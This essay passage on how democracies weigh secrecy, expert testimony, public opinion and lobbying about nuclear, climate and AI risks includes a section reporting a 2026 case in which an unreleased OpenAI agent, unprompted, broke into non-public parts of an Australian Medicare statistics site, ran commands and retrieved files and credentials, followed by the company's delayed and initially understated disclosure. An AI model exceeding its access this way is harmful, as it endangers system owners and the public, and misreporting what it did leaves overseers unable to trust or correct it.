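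Keeping any single technical fact secret usually looks sensible. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same document from which two officials had deleted different passages, and by comparing them he could sometimes read what one official had deleted. Most of it was dull, such as the size of a nozzle, and publishing it would not have improved democratic debate. The harm is that so many of these secrets have accumulated that people have come to believe the whole subject is closed to them. Even scholars told Wellerstein that too much was secret for anyone to discuss the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. He thinks they were wrong, because plenty of information about it is public.

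Officials can also use secrecy to hide their own failures. The legal scholar Sudha Setty, writing in the same roundtable, discusses *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 case that began when an Air Force bomber crashed and killed civilian engineers. Their widows sued, the government refused to hand over the accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. Wellerstein calls the government's conduct outright fraud, though a federal appeals court held in 2005 that the government had not committed fraud on the court.

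A workable rule is that citizens need any fact that could change which policy a reasonable person prefers, but not details that are useful mainly for building or attacking something. The public should know how many warheads there are, who can order their use, what kinds of target they threaten and how often accidents happen, but doesn't need the dimensions of a component. The American government made a similar distinction within a week of bombing Hiroshima, when it published an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. He wrote in his preface that citizens could carry out their responsibility for national policy wisely only if they were informed. His report, which Soviet scientists had in Russian by late 1946, covered the basic physics and the organisation of the project but left out much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering.

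The public needs some facts that would also help an enemy. In 1947 the United States had about a dozen atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recited the number from memory rather than put it in a document for the president. Americans needed that number to decide whether to rely on the bomb to hold back the Soviet army, but it would also have been useful to Stalin. Lilienthal was probably right to protect it then. But the reason for secrecy weakened as the arsenal grew, to about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the government did not publish its complete yearly totals until 2010. Secrecy of this kind should expire unless someone can give a new reason for it.

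The line is also hard to enforce from outside. In 1979 the US government won a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing drawings of the inside of a hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case when a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine then published the drawings. Wilson (2021) recounts in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* that the journalist Howard Morland had little training in physics and pieced the drawings together from interviews and encyclopedia articles. Morland succeeded in showing that official secrecy was hollow, as he had intended, but it is less clear that readers needed the drawings to judge American nuclear policy.

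Secrecy may be more useful for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Wellerstein points out that the code of a computer virus is itself the weapon and does not need to be manufactured. The same is nearly true of a trained AI model, since anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run it. This gives companies a good reason to guard the model and any instructions for misusing it, but it does not justify hiding what the model has done.

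### The Medicare portal

A case from 2026 shows how a company can control what the public knows without a secrecy law. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was training and testing an unreleased AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser. According to the company's description, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities across the state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the answer, it got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own.

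Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister later tabled in parliament, show what happened next. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses Australian time. Some other accounts give the US date of the breach, 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. |
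| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website |
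| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The public therefore learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days nobody had noticed it, for at least 29 OpenAI knew but the Australian government did not, and for the last 14 the news was moving through the government. Albanese complained about the company's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

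The government's two-week silence is easier to defend than OpenAI's month-long one. Security researchers commonly tell the owner of a faulty system before they tell the public, so that the owner can repair it before criminals learn of the fault. This practice could justify some of the government's delay but not OpenAI's, because the agency could not repair a weakness it had not heard about.

OpenAI wrote in its first email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, meaning passwords or keys, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. A month's wait had not produced an accurate account, which weakens any defence that the company needed the time to establish the facts. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, came close to conceding the point at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, where he apologised and said that it was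 "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

As far as anyone knows, the harm was small. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records, and that the affected pages on three other Australian sites exposed mostly statistics and technical information. But at first Australians had to rely largely on the company's word for this, because OpenAI held the records of what its agent had done. The company also decided when to tell them. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, in The Standard, reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they had discretion over notification. The government now plans a law to make notification compulsory.

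Citizens needed to know that an AI system had broken into a government website while looking for an ordinary statistic, that nobody had told it to break in, and that its makers took weeks to notice. Any of these facts could change someone's view of how freely companies should test such systems. The exact commands the system used could have stayed private until the agency had fixed the website.

### Doubt as a product

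Exxon's scientists, by contrast, published much of what they knew about climate change. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) gathered every available warming forecast that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, documented between 1977 and 2003, and compared each with the temperatures that followed. A forecast can fail because scientists misunderstood the climate or misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit, so the comparison has to allow for both.

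Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched the forecasts of independent scientists within the margin of error. Exxon's researchers also rejected the prediction of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to first become detectable around 2000, which was about right. Supran and colleagues cite documents showing that the largest American oil and gas trade association had also known of the danger since at least the 1950s, and the coal industry since at least the 1960s.

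ExxonMobil's public statements differed from its internal documents and scientific papers. In a press release, PIK's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses the company of exaggerating uncertainty, criticising climate models and pretending not to know whether human-caused warming would ever be measurable. He and Naomi Oreskes had compared the company's documents in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017). Of those that took a position, about 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the scientific papers accepted that humans were warming the planet. Among the opinion-style advertisements the company placed in the *New York Times*, 12% accepted it and 81% expressed doubt.

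ExxonMobil has denied misleading anyone and points out, correctly, that its scientists published their work openly. This answers the charge that the company kept its science secret, but not the charge that its advertisements misled the public. Far more people read newspapers than scientific journals, so a company can publish the facts in journals and still keep most citizens from learning them.

Oreskes, a historian of science, and Erik Conway trace this method to the tobacco industry in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In 1953 American cigarette makers, facing evidence that smoking caused cancer, hired a public relations firm and began paying for research that would keep the question open. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". The companies only had to persuade smokers, juries and politicians that scientists were still arguing, not prove that cigarettes were safe.

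The book follows a small group of physicists who took part in several such disputes. Frederick Seitz had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences before he helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute research money. In 1984 he co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute to support President Reagan's missile defence plan, and members of the institute later questioned the science of climate change. Oreskes and Conway think the main motive was political. These men had spent the Cold War opposing communism, and they saw environmental regulation as a step toward government control of the economy.

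This explanation fits the physicists better than the companies, which had profits to protect. It is hard to say how much the campaign delayed action, because voters who dislike expensive petrol had their own reasons to welcome doubt. Some doubt was also honest, since scientists in 1980, including Exxon's, were unsure how fast the planet would warm. But an honest doubter drops a doubt once the evidence resolves it, and the gap between Exxon's papers and its advertisements suggests that the company's advertisers did not.

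### How laypeople can judge experts

Most people cannot tell a good climate model from a bad one. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that when two apparent experts disagree, people in this position can look at how each answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what credentials each has, what interests might bias them, and how often each has been right before.

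A quick, confident debater may win an exchange while being wrong. Agreement among more experts adds evidence only if they, like the voters in Condorcet's jury theorem, have judged with some independence. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not, and each expert judges correctly 80% of the time. If one expert says the danger is real, the chance that it is rises to 80%. A second expert who agrees after judging independently raises it to about 94%, but one who merely repeats the first leaves it at 80%.

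Goldman puts most hope in track records, because a layperson can sometimes check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. Anyone can look up on the right day and see whether an eclipse that an astronomer predicted happens. Supran and colleagues checked the predictions of Exxon's scientists in the same way.

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, turned ideas like these into practical criteria in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She thinks that people with an ordinary education and web access can apply them. To judge expertise, readers should ask whether the speaker does research in the relevant field, and rank specialists above scientists from other fields. They should doubt the honesty of speakers who have hidden a conflict of interest or misquoted opponents. She considers speakers irresponsible if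 they avoid review by other specialists or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. Finally, readers should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree.

Anderson's ranking by field matters because of people like Seitz. As a former president of the National Academy, he scores well on Goldman's test of credentials, but he specialized in the physics of solids. In 1998 he wrote a letter supporting a petition against climate treaties. The petition eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but signing it required only a degree in science or a related subject. A newspaper reader could have found out about this requirement without knowing any physics.

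Climate science passes these tests easily. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change in the Peer-Reviewed Scientific Literature*, examined a random sample of 3,000 papers and found four that doubted human-caused warming. Many of the others took no explicit position, so the count is better evidence that dissent is rare among specialists than that most of them have thought the question through. The evidence also comes from separate sources, including thermometers, satellites and ice cores. Some of the most telling witnesses worked for Exxon, whose business gave them a strong reason to hope for a different result. Specialists agree on the cause of the warming, but this agreement does not extend to how much a country should spend on stopping it.

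Anderson's tests for judging experts seem easy, yet many people still reject the science. She partly blames the news media, which gave a few dissenters as much space as the whole field, and partly people's habit of listening to those who share their outlook. Her tests help only people who already want to know whom to trust.

On AI risk, the same tests don't tell a layperson which experts to believe. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for work on the methods behind today's systems. LeCun has called the idea that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous", and comparing credentials won't settle their disagreement. Counting expert opinions doesn't help much either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median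 estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

People who sell AI systems have a reason to play down the danger, though critics suspect some companies of exaggerating it to make their products sound powerful or to get rules that would burden smaller rivals. Researchers who study AI risk depend on donors who believe in it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, which counts in favour of his sincerity. LeCun was working for Meta at the time, but that does not show he was insincere.

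Experts' track records are mixed too. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. In 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text alone, however large, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering questions like this correctly. Even a perfect record on such predictions would not show who is right about extinction, which nobody can check afterwards.

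Anderson's criteria still help somewhat here, because a reader can use them to ignore people who don't know the field or who misstate what their opponents believe. But qualified and apparently honest people remain on both sides, so a layperson has no good reason to adopt either side's confidence. She does have reason to reject both the claim that only cranks worry about AI and the claim that disaster is settled science.

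### Bodies that assess the science

Few citizens will look up the careers of thousands of scientists, so governments have set up bodies to do some of the sorting for them. The oldest of the three that matter here is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees, seeking a balance of expertise and regions. The authors assess published research and do no new research for the reports. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must respond to every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies. For its 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors answered more than 78,000 comments.

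Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and the authors can refuse wording that the underlying report does not support. Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but it also gives each government a chance to remove what it dislikes. In 2014 delegates cut one summary's charts of emissions by country income group, although the charts stayed in the full report.

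The IPCC uses fixed terms for uncertainty. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "likely" at least 66%. When authors can't give a number, they rate their confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Readers can therefore distinguish a finding based on little evidence from one on which good studies conflict.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Bengio chairs it and leads about a hundred expert writers and advisers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, as do reviewers from companies and civil society. The chair and writers have the final say on the text, which does not need government approval. This makes the report quicker to produce, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, whereas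 a full IPCC cycle takes five years or more. It also means that readers depend more on the chair's fairness, and Bengio has a well-known position on the most disputed question, whether humans could lose control of AI. The report handles that question by describing the split among experts. The 2025 edition said that some find a loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it a modest possibility that deserves attention because it would be so severe. This is honest, but it tells a citizen less about why the experts differ than the IPCC's scale would.

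The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI with a broad membership. The Secretary-General recommends 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them to serve as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, welcomed the panel's first assessment, which appeared on 1 July 2026. She is hardly a neutral judge, because she runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, and co-led a session at the UN's dialogue on AI the following week. But she is right that a scientific assessment earns trust when its authors publish it and let others challenge and revise it. The resolution that set up the panel covers who may serve in more detail than how members should review drafts or record dissent. If the panel published review comments, as the IPCC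 does, outsiders could see which objections it accepted and which it rejected.

Nuclear weapons had no comparable body for most of their history, partly because governments held so much of the evidence. In 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, with a report due in 2027. The panel can estimate how much soot burning cities would send into the atmosphere and how many harvests would fail, but it will have to guess which cities would burn, because war plans are secret.

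## How people judge dangers that have never happened

Suppose the UN panel reports in 2027 that smoke from a nuclear war would starve two billion people. Readers would have to decide how seriously to take that figure and what they want their government to do about it, though nobody alive has seen such a famine. Psychologists have found that people in this position rely heavily on how frightening a danger feels and on what their political allies think of it. It isn't foolish to rely on either, but both can badly mislead the public.

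### Dread and the number of deaths

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of laypeople in Oregon and a panel of risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first. The experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles at the top. The laypeople estimated that nuclear power would kill fewer Americans in an average year than anything else on the list, but they expected it to kill far more in a disastrous year.

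*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarises research showing that people dread a hazard when it seems uncontrollable, deadly, unfair in whom it harms and able to kill many at once. Separately, they see a hazard as unknown when it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Dread matters more for policy, because the more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. An AI system that escaped human control would have almost all of these qualities. Climate change has fewer, since it arrives through familiar droughts and storms. This may be one reason many people who accept the science feel little alarm.

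Laypeople's dread can be a reasonable response to dangers without precedent, although experts sometimes treat it as a mistake that better information would correct. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths, which can't measure the risk of something that has never happened, such as human extinction. For such dangers, it is better to ask how bad the worst year could be. But dread can also mislead. The students who ranked nuclear power first put medical X-rays seventeenth, while the experts put them seventh. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg also pointed out that dread explains average ratings of different hazards much better than it explains why one person worries more than another.

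Feelings also respond weakly to scale. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People wanted eleven times as many lives saved for the same money, apparently because they were judging the proportion saved. Judged that way, a measure that would save 100,000 people in a war that threatens billions would seem barely worthwhile.

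Some related findings have not replicated well. In a 2007 experiment, people gave about twice as much to a named hungry girl as to an appeal based on statistics about millions of people. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated it with about 1,000 people and found no such difference. People do seem to struggle to value large numbers of lives consistently, but a single named person may not always move them more than statistics do.

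### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone would also prevent everything that later generations might have done.

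Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with about 2,500 people in the United States and Britain. Most thought humanity needs to prevent its own extinction. But in the main American experiment, only about 23% agreed with Parfit that going from a catastrophe that kills 80% of people to extinction is a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to one that kills 80%.

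The researchers then varied the story. When the victims were zebras, about 44% thought the final step was worse. When the catastrophe sterilised people without killing anyone, about 47% did. Both results suggest that people who read the original version were thinking about individual deaths, most of which occur when the first 80% of people die. Reminding people to consider the long-term consequences raised the share to about half. Telling them that humanity would otherwise have a future better than today's in every way raised it to about 77%.

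The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had told participants the answer to the hardest part of the question, whether the future will be good. The reminder about long-term consequences is better evidence of what reflection does, and it left people evenly split. People's first answers are therefore a poor guide to what they would think after an hour's discussion, but reflection won't necessarily bring everyone to agree with Parfit. The disagreement also matters in practice. Someone who agrees with him would spend more on shelters and seed stores to help a few survivors rebuild, while someone who counts deaths would spend the money on making the war less likely.

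### Reading the evidence as a partisan

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested the scientific knowledge and numerical skill of 1,540 American adults and asked them how serious a risk climate change was (*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, 2012). People with higher scores were, on average, slightly less worried. Concern rose with knowledge among people with egalitarian values but fell among those who valued hierarchy and freedom from regulation, so the best-informed members of the two groups disagreed the most. These results are evidence against the idea that people misjudge climate change because they understand too little science, since in that case those who knew the most should have worried the most and agreed with each other.

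Kahan's explanation, which extends Bryan Caplan's idea of rational irrationality, is that clever people use their skill to defend their group's beliefs so that they can keep their place in it. He tested this by showing people a table of invented results for a skin cream. In the table, 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream got better (75%), as did 107 of the 128 who didn't (84%). The patients who didn't use the cream did better, but this is easy to miss because more users recovered in total. Numerate people usually got this right. When the same numbers described gun control and crime, they did much better if the correct answer suited their politics, and this partisan gap was wider among them than among less numerate people.

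Later tests of this second claim conflict. Nurse and Grant (2020) reported the same pattern with climate data in Australia, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. The original survey pattern is better supported, since Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found in a separate national survey that better-educated Americans were also more divided about climate change.

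People could also end up divided without distorting the evidence. Druckman and McGrath (2019) point out that a conservative and a liberal who trust different scientists and newspapers can both reason carefully from what those sources report and still reach opposite conclusions. Experiments seldom separate this difference in trust from motivated reasoning, though the two have different remedies. If trust is the problem, a conservative farmer or general who accepts climate science could change other conservatives' minds. If people are protecting their place in a group, such a messenger helps only by making it safe for them to agree.

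### Would Americans use nuclear weapons?

In 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. By 2015, the share who thought it justified had fallen to 56%, and many scholars believed that a "nuclear taboo" had developed. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) doubted this, because people can answer a question about the past without having to give anything up. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, they put Americans in a position like President Truman's.

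A survey asked people to imagine that Iran had killed 2,403 American sailors in an attack on an aircraft carrier, the same number of Americans as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, the invasion stalls, and another 20,000 American soldiers would die taking Tehran. The alternative is to drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrender. When the bomb was expected to kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, about 56% of people preferred it and 59% would approve if the president used it. When it was expected to kill two million, twenty times as many, 48% preferred it, but about 60% would still approve.

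Critics have mostly accepted these numbers but disputed what they mean. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, reworked a conventional-bombing version of the experiment and found that support fell when the survey prompted people to think about law and ethics. Koch and Wells (2021), in *Still Taboo?*, found that Americans became less willing to use nuclear weapons after reading vivid details of what a strike would do. The main version of the original scenario also offered people only a bloody invasion or a massacre, when a real public would ask about a ceasefire.

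These criticisms make the result less shocking but not reassuring. A president who wanted to use the bomb would describe the crisis much as Sagan and Valentino did, and would be unlikely to begin with the laws of war. The result is better read as evidence that public restraint depends on what people have in mind when they choose. That is a reason to discuss nuclear targets in peacetime, when there is time to describe the burns a strike would cause.

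### What people think everyone else thinks

A citizen's view of a policy also depends on whether she expects others to do their share. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked each person whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 people in their country would do the same. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%, and people guessed too low in every country. The surveys also found that 89% wanted their government to do more.

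People probably overstated their willingness, because nobody had to pay. Some error in the guesses is also unavoidable, since people who have no idea tend to answer near 50%. But that can't explain an average guess below half. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found a larger gap for actual policies in the United States. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the major climate policies in the survey, while people estimated that only 37% to 43% did.

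Such mistakes can sustain themselves, because people who believe they are in a minority keep quiet, their silence leads others to believe the same, and politicians who share the mistake expect to win no votes by acting. Publishing the true figure from a poll can help break this circle, so polls can be useful to a democracy even when the answers are hasty.

### American opinion on AI in autumn 2026

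In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger of AI, and the company's chief executive called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 69% had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown, while 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

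Other polls found similar views. From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. According to the headline of *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

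Many Americans held this view months before the warnings of September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said so in February. The gap between the parties may have widened since then. In a poll by The Economist and YouGov (2026) that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was moving too quickly. By late September, Ortutay and Sanders report, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. Between those two polls, President Trump came out against a slowdown. Different pollsters and questions could explain some of the change, but it would also fit with Republicans having begun to follow Trump on AI, as people in both parties followed their leaders on climate change.

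Opinion on extinction is much harder to measure, because the share of people who are worried depends on the question. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, putting some questions to only half of them. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's report, reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). Two weeks earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

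The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico in mid-September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports most of the answers. A year earlier, Yahoo and YouGov asked 1,770 adults yet another version of the question, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports their answers.

| Fieldwork or release | What people answered | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
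| 9–13 October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Blaze |
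| 23–27 October 2025 | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Android Central |

A campaigner could truthfully say either that a third of Americans fear extinction from AI or that nearly three-quarters do. Some summaries make the confusion worse. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, a Polish news article, added up the top three answers in the Politico poll and reported that 63% of Americans saw a serious threat, but that figure includes the 26% who called the risk moderate.

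Polls outside the United States are rarer, and they don't always show the same divisions. A Russian online survey of 1,800 adults, conducted from 3 to 6 November 2026 and reported in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, found that 59% considered fears of losing control over AI definitely or probably justified, while 31% considered them exaggerated. Older Russians were more worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the American polls by AP-NORC and ABC, younger people were more negative about AI.

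### Why a poll answer is not a considered judgement

People polled about AI answer within seconds, often without having had a settled opinion before the call. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind. People may even give opinions on subjects they have never heard of. Around 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about repealing the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

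The Yahoo poll shows something similar about AI. According to Android Central, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% called both outcomes likely. A few may have thought that a less intelligent machine could still escape human control, but most probably considered each statement separately and found it plausible.

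Poll results also depend on the options offered. Besides "don't know", the Politico poll offered only pausing AI development or continuing it. The pause option included the reason that AI was already good enough, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, and 48% chose it, against 31% for continuing. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 47% preferred to slow down, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Many people who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

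The answers are still informative. In every version of the question in 2026, more people favored caution than speed, even when pollsters mentioned a drawback. The Straits Times reports that 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But the drawbacks were vague. No pollster asked whether people would accept a later cancer drug or a smaller pension in exchange for more testing.

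Voters agree much less about who should oversee AI than about the need for caution. In December 2025, Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters and found that eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid development. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Legislators can learn from this poll that most voters want caution, but not which law they would support. To decide that, voters would need to hear what each proposal does, listen to its opponents and have a chance to change their minds. Opinions on other subjects often shift when citizens get this chance.

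### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think the public should not spend its attention on extinction at all. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, frequent comparisons of machines to conscious humans, and little discussion of who owns the infrastructure or how companies use their power. They argue that this speculation makes it harder to regulate existing harms, such as biased policing and dependence on a few large firms. One example they give is a Californian bill on catastrophic harms, which critics accused of steering the debate toward hypothetical systems and which the governor vetoed in 2024.

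Their criticism of the papers could be right and still not show that anyone has been distracted. They searched for literature in September 2024. Since then, AI agents have broken into real computer systems without being instructed to, which makes at least some loss of control less speculative. Researchers can also test whether fear of extinction displaces other worries.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group remained more concerned about the present harms than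 about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. We can conclude less from it about attention, which is limited. A newspaper has one front page, and a parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction can't spend the same month on policing software. Sisco and colleagues (2023) found a similar difference during the Covid pandemic, when people gave climate change less attention but didn't worry less about it. Bareis and colleagues could therefore still be right about legislators, but to show it they would need evidence that a particular measure against present harms failed because its supporters had turned their attention to extinction. The European Union's AI Act is an example against their claim, since it bans certain present uses, such as social scoring, and also puts duties on the makers of models that might cause large-scale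 harm.

Campaigners who do fear extinction have reasons to talk about other risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about things unconnected with their own lives. They work for campaign and policy organisations, so they were looking for messages that move people rather than messages that inform them.

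The result is consistent with how people answer open-ended questions. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of respondents rated the risks of AI to society as high. When asked for their main reason, 27% of this group mentioned the loss of human skills and connections, 18% false information, and 17% people's ability to control AI.

The evidence for the result is stronger than the evidence that fear of death explains it. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022), a project by 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce a classic experiment in which reminders of death made people defend their own worldview. Nuclear weapons also once mobilised millions of people, and about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war in Kansas. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers then had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that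 many remembered bombed cities. That is plausible, and it implies that extinction from AI might become easier to imagine as incidents accumulate. Their test was done before the warnings of September 2026, so it can't show how people would respond now.

Even if the advice from Trippenbach and colleagues works, it hinders deliberation. They hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. But a law that keeps chatbots away from teenagers does nothing to stop a laboratory from losing control of an AI system, and voters who were never told about that danger can't notice that the law doesn't address it. Campaigners who believe that extinction is possible should say so and explain why, while also discussing the harms that people already recognise.

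## How money and concentrated power make voices unequal

Even when voters know about a danger and have thought carefully about it, other people's reasons can count for more than theirs. Equal votes don't prevent this, because much of what matters happens before anyone votes. Suppose a parliament chooses fairly between two AI bills, and lobbyists for the largest AI companies helped to draft both. A citizen who wanted a stricter third bill still has an equal vote, but she can't use it to support that bill. Edmundson (2015), in *Roll Over, De Tocqueville*, quotes John Rawls's warning that where private donors pay for parties and elections, the wishes of dominant interests limit what is considered in politics.

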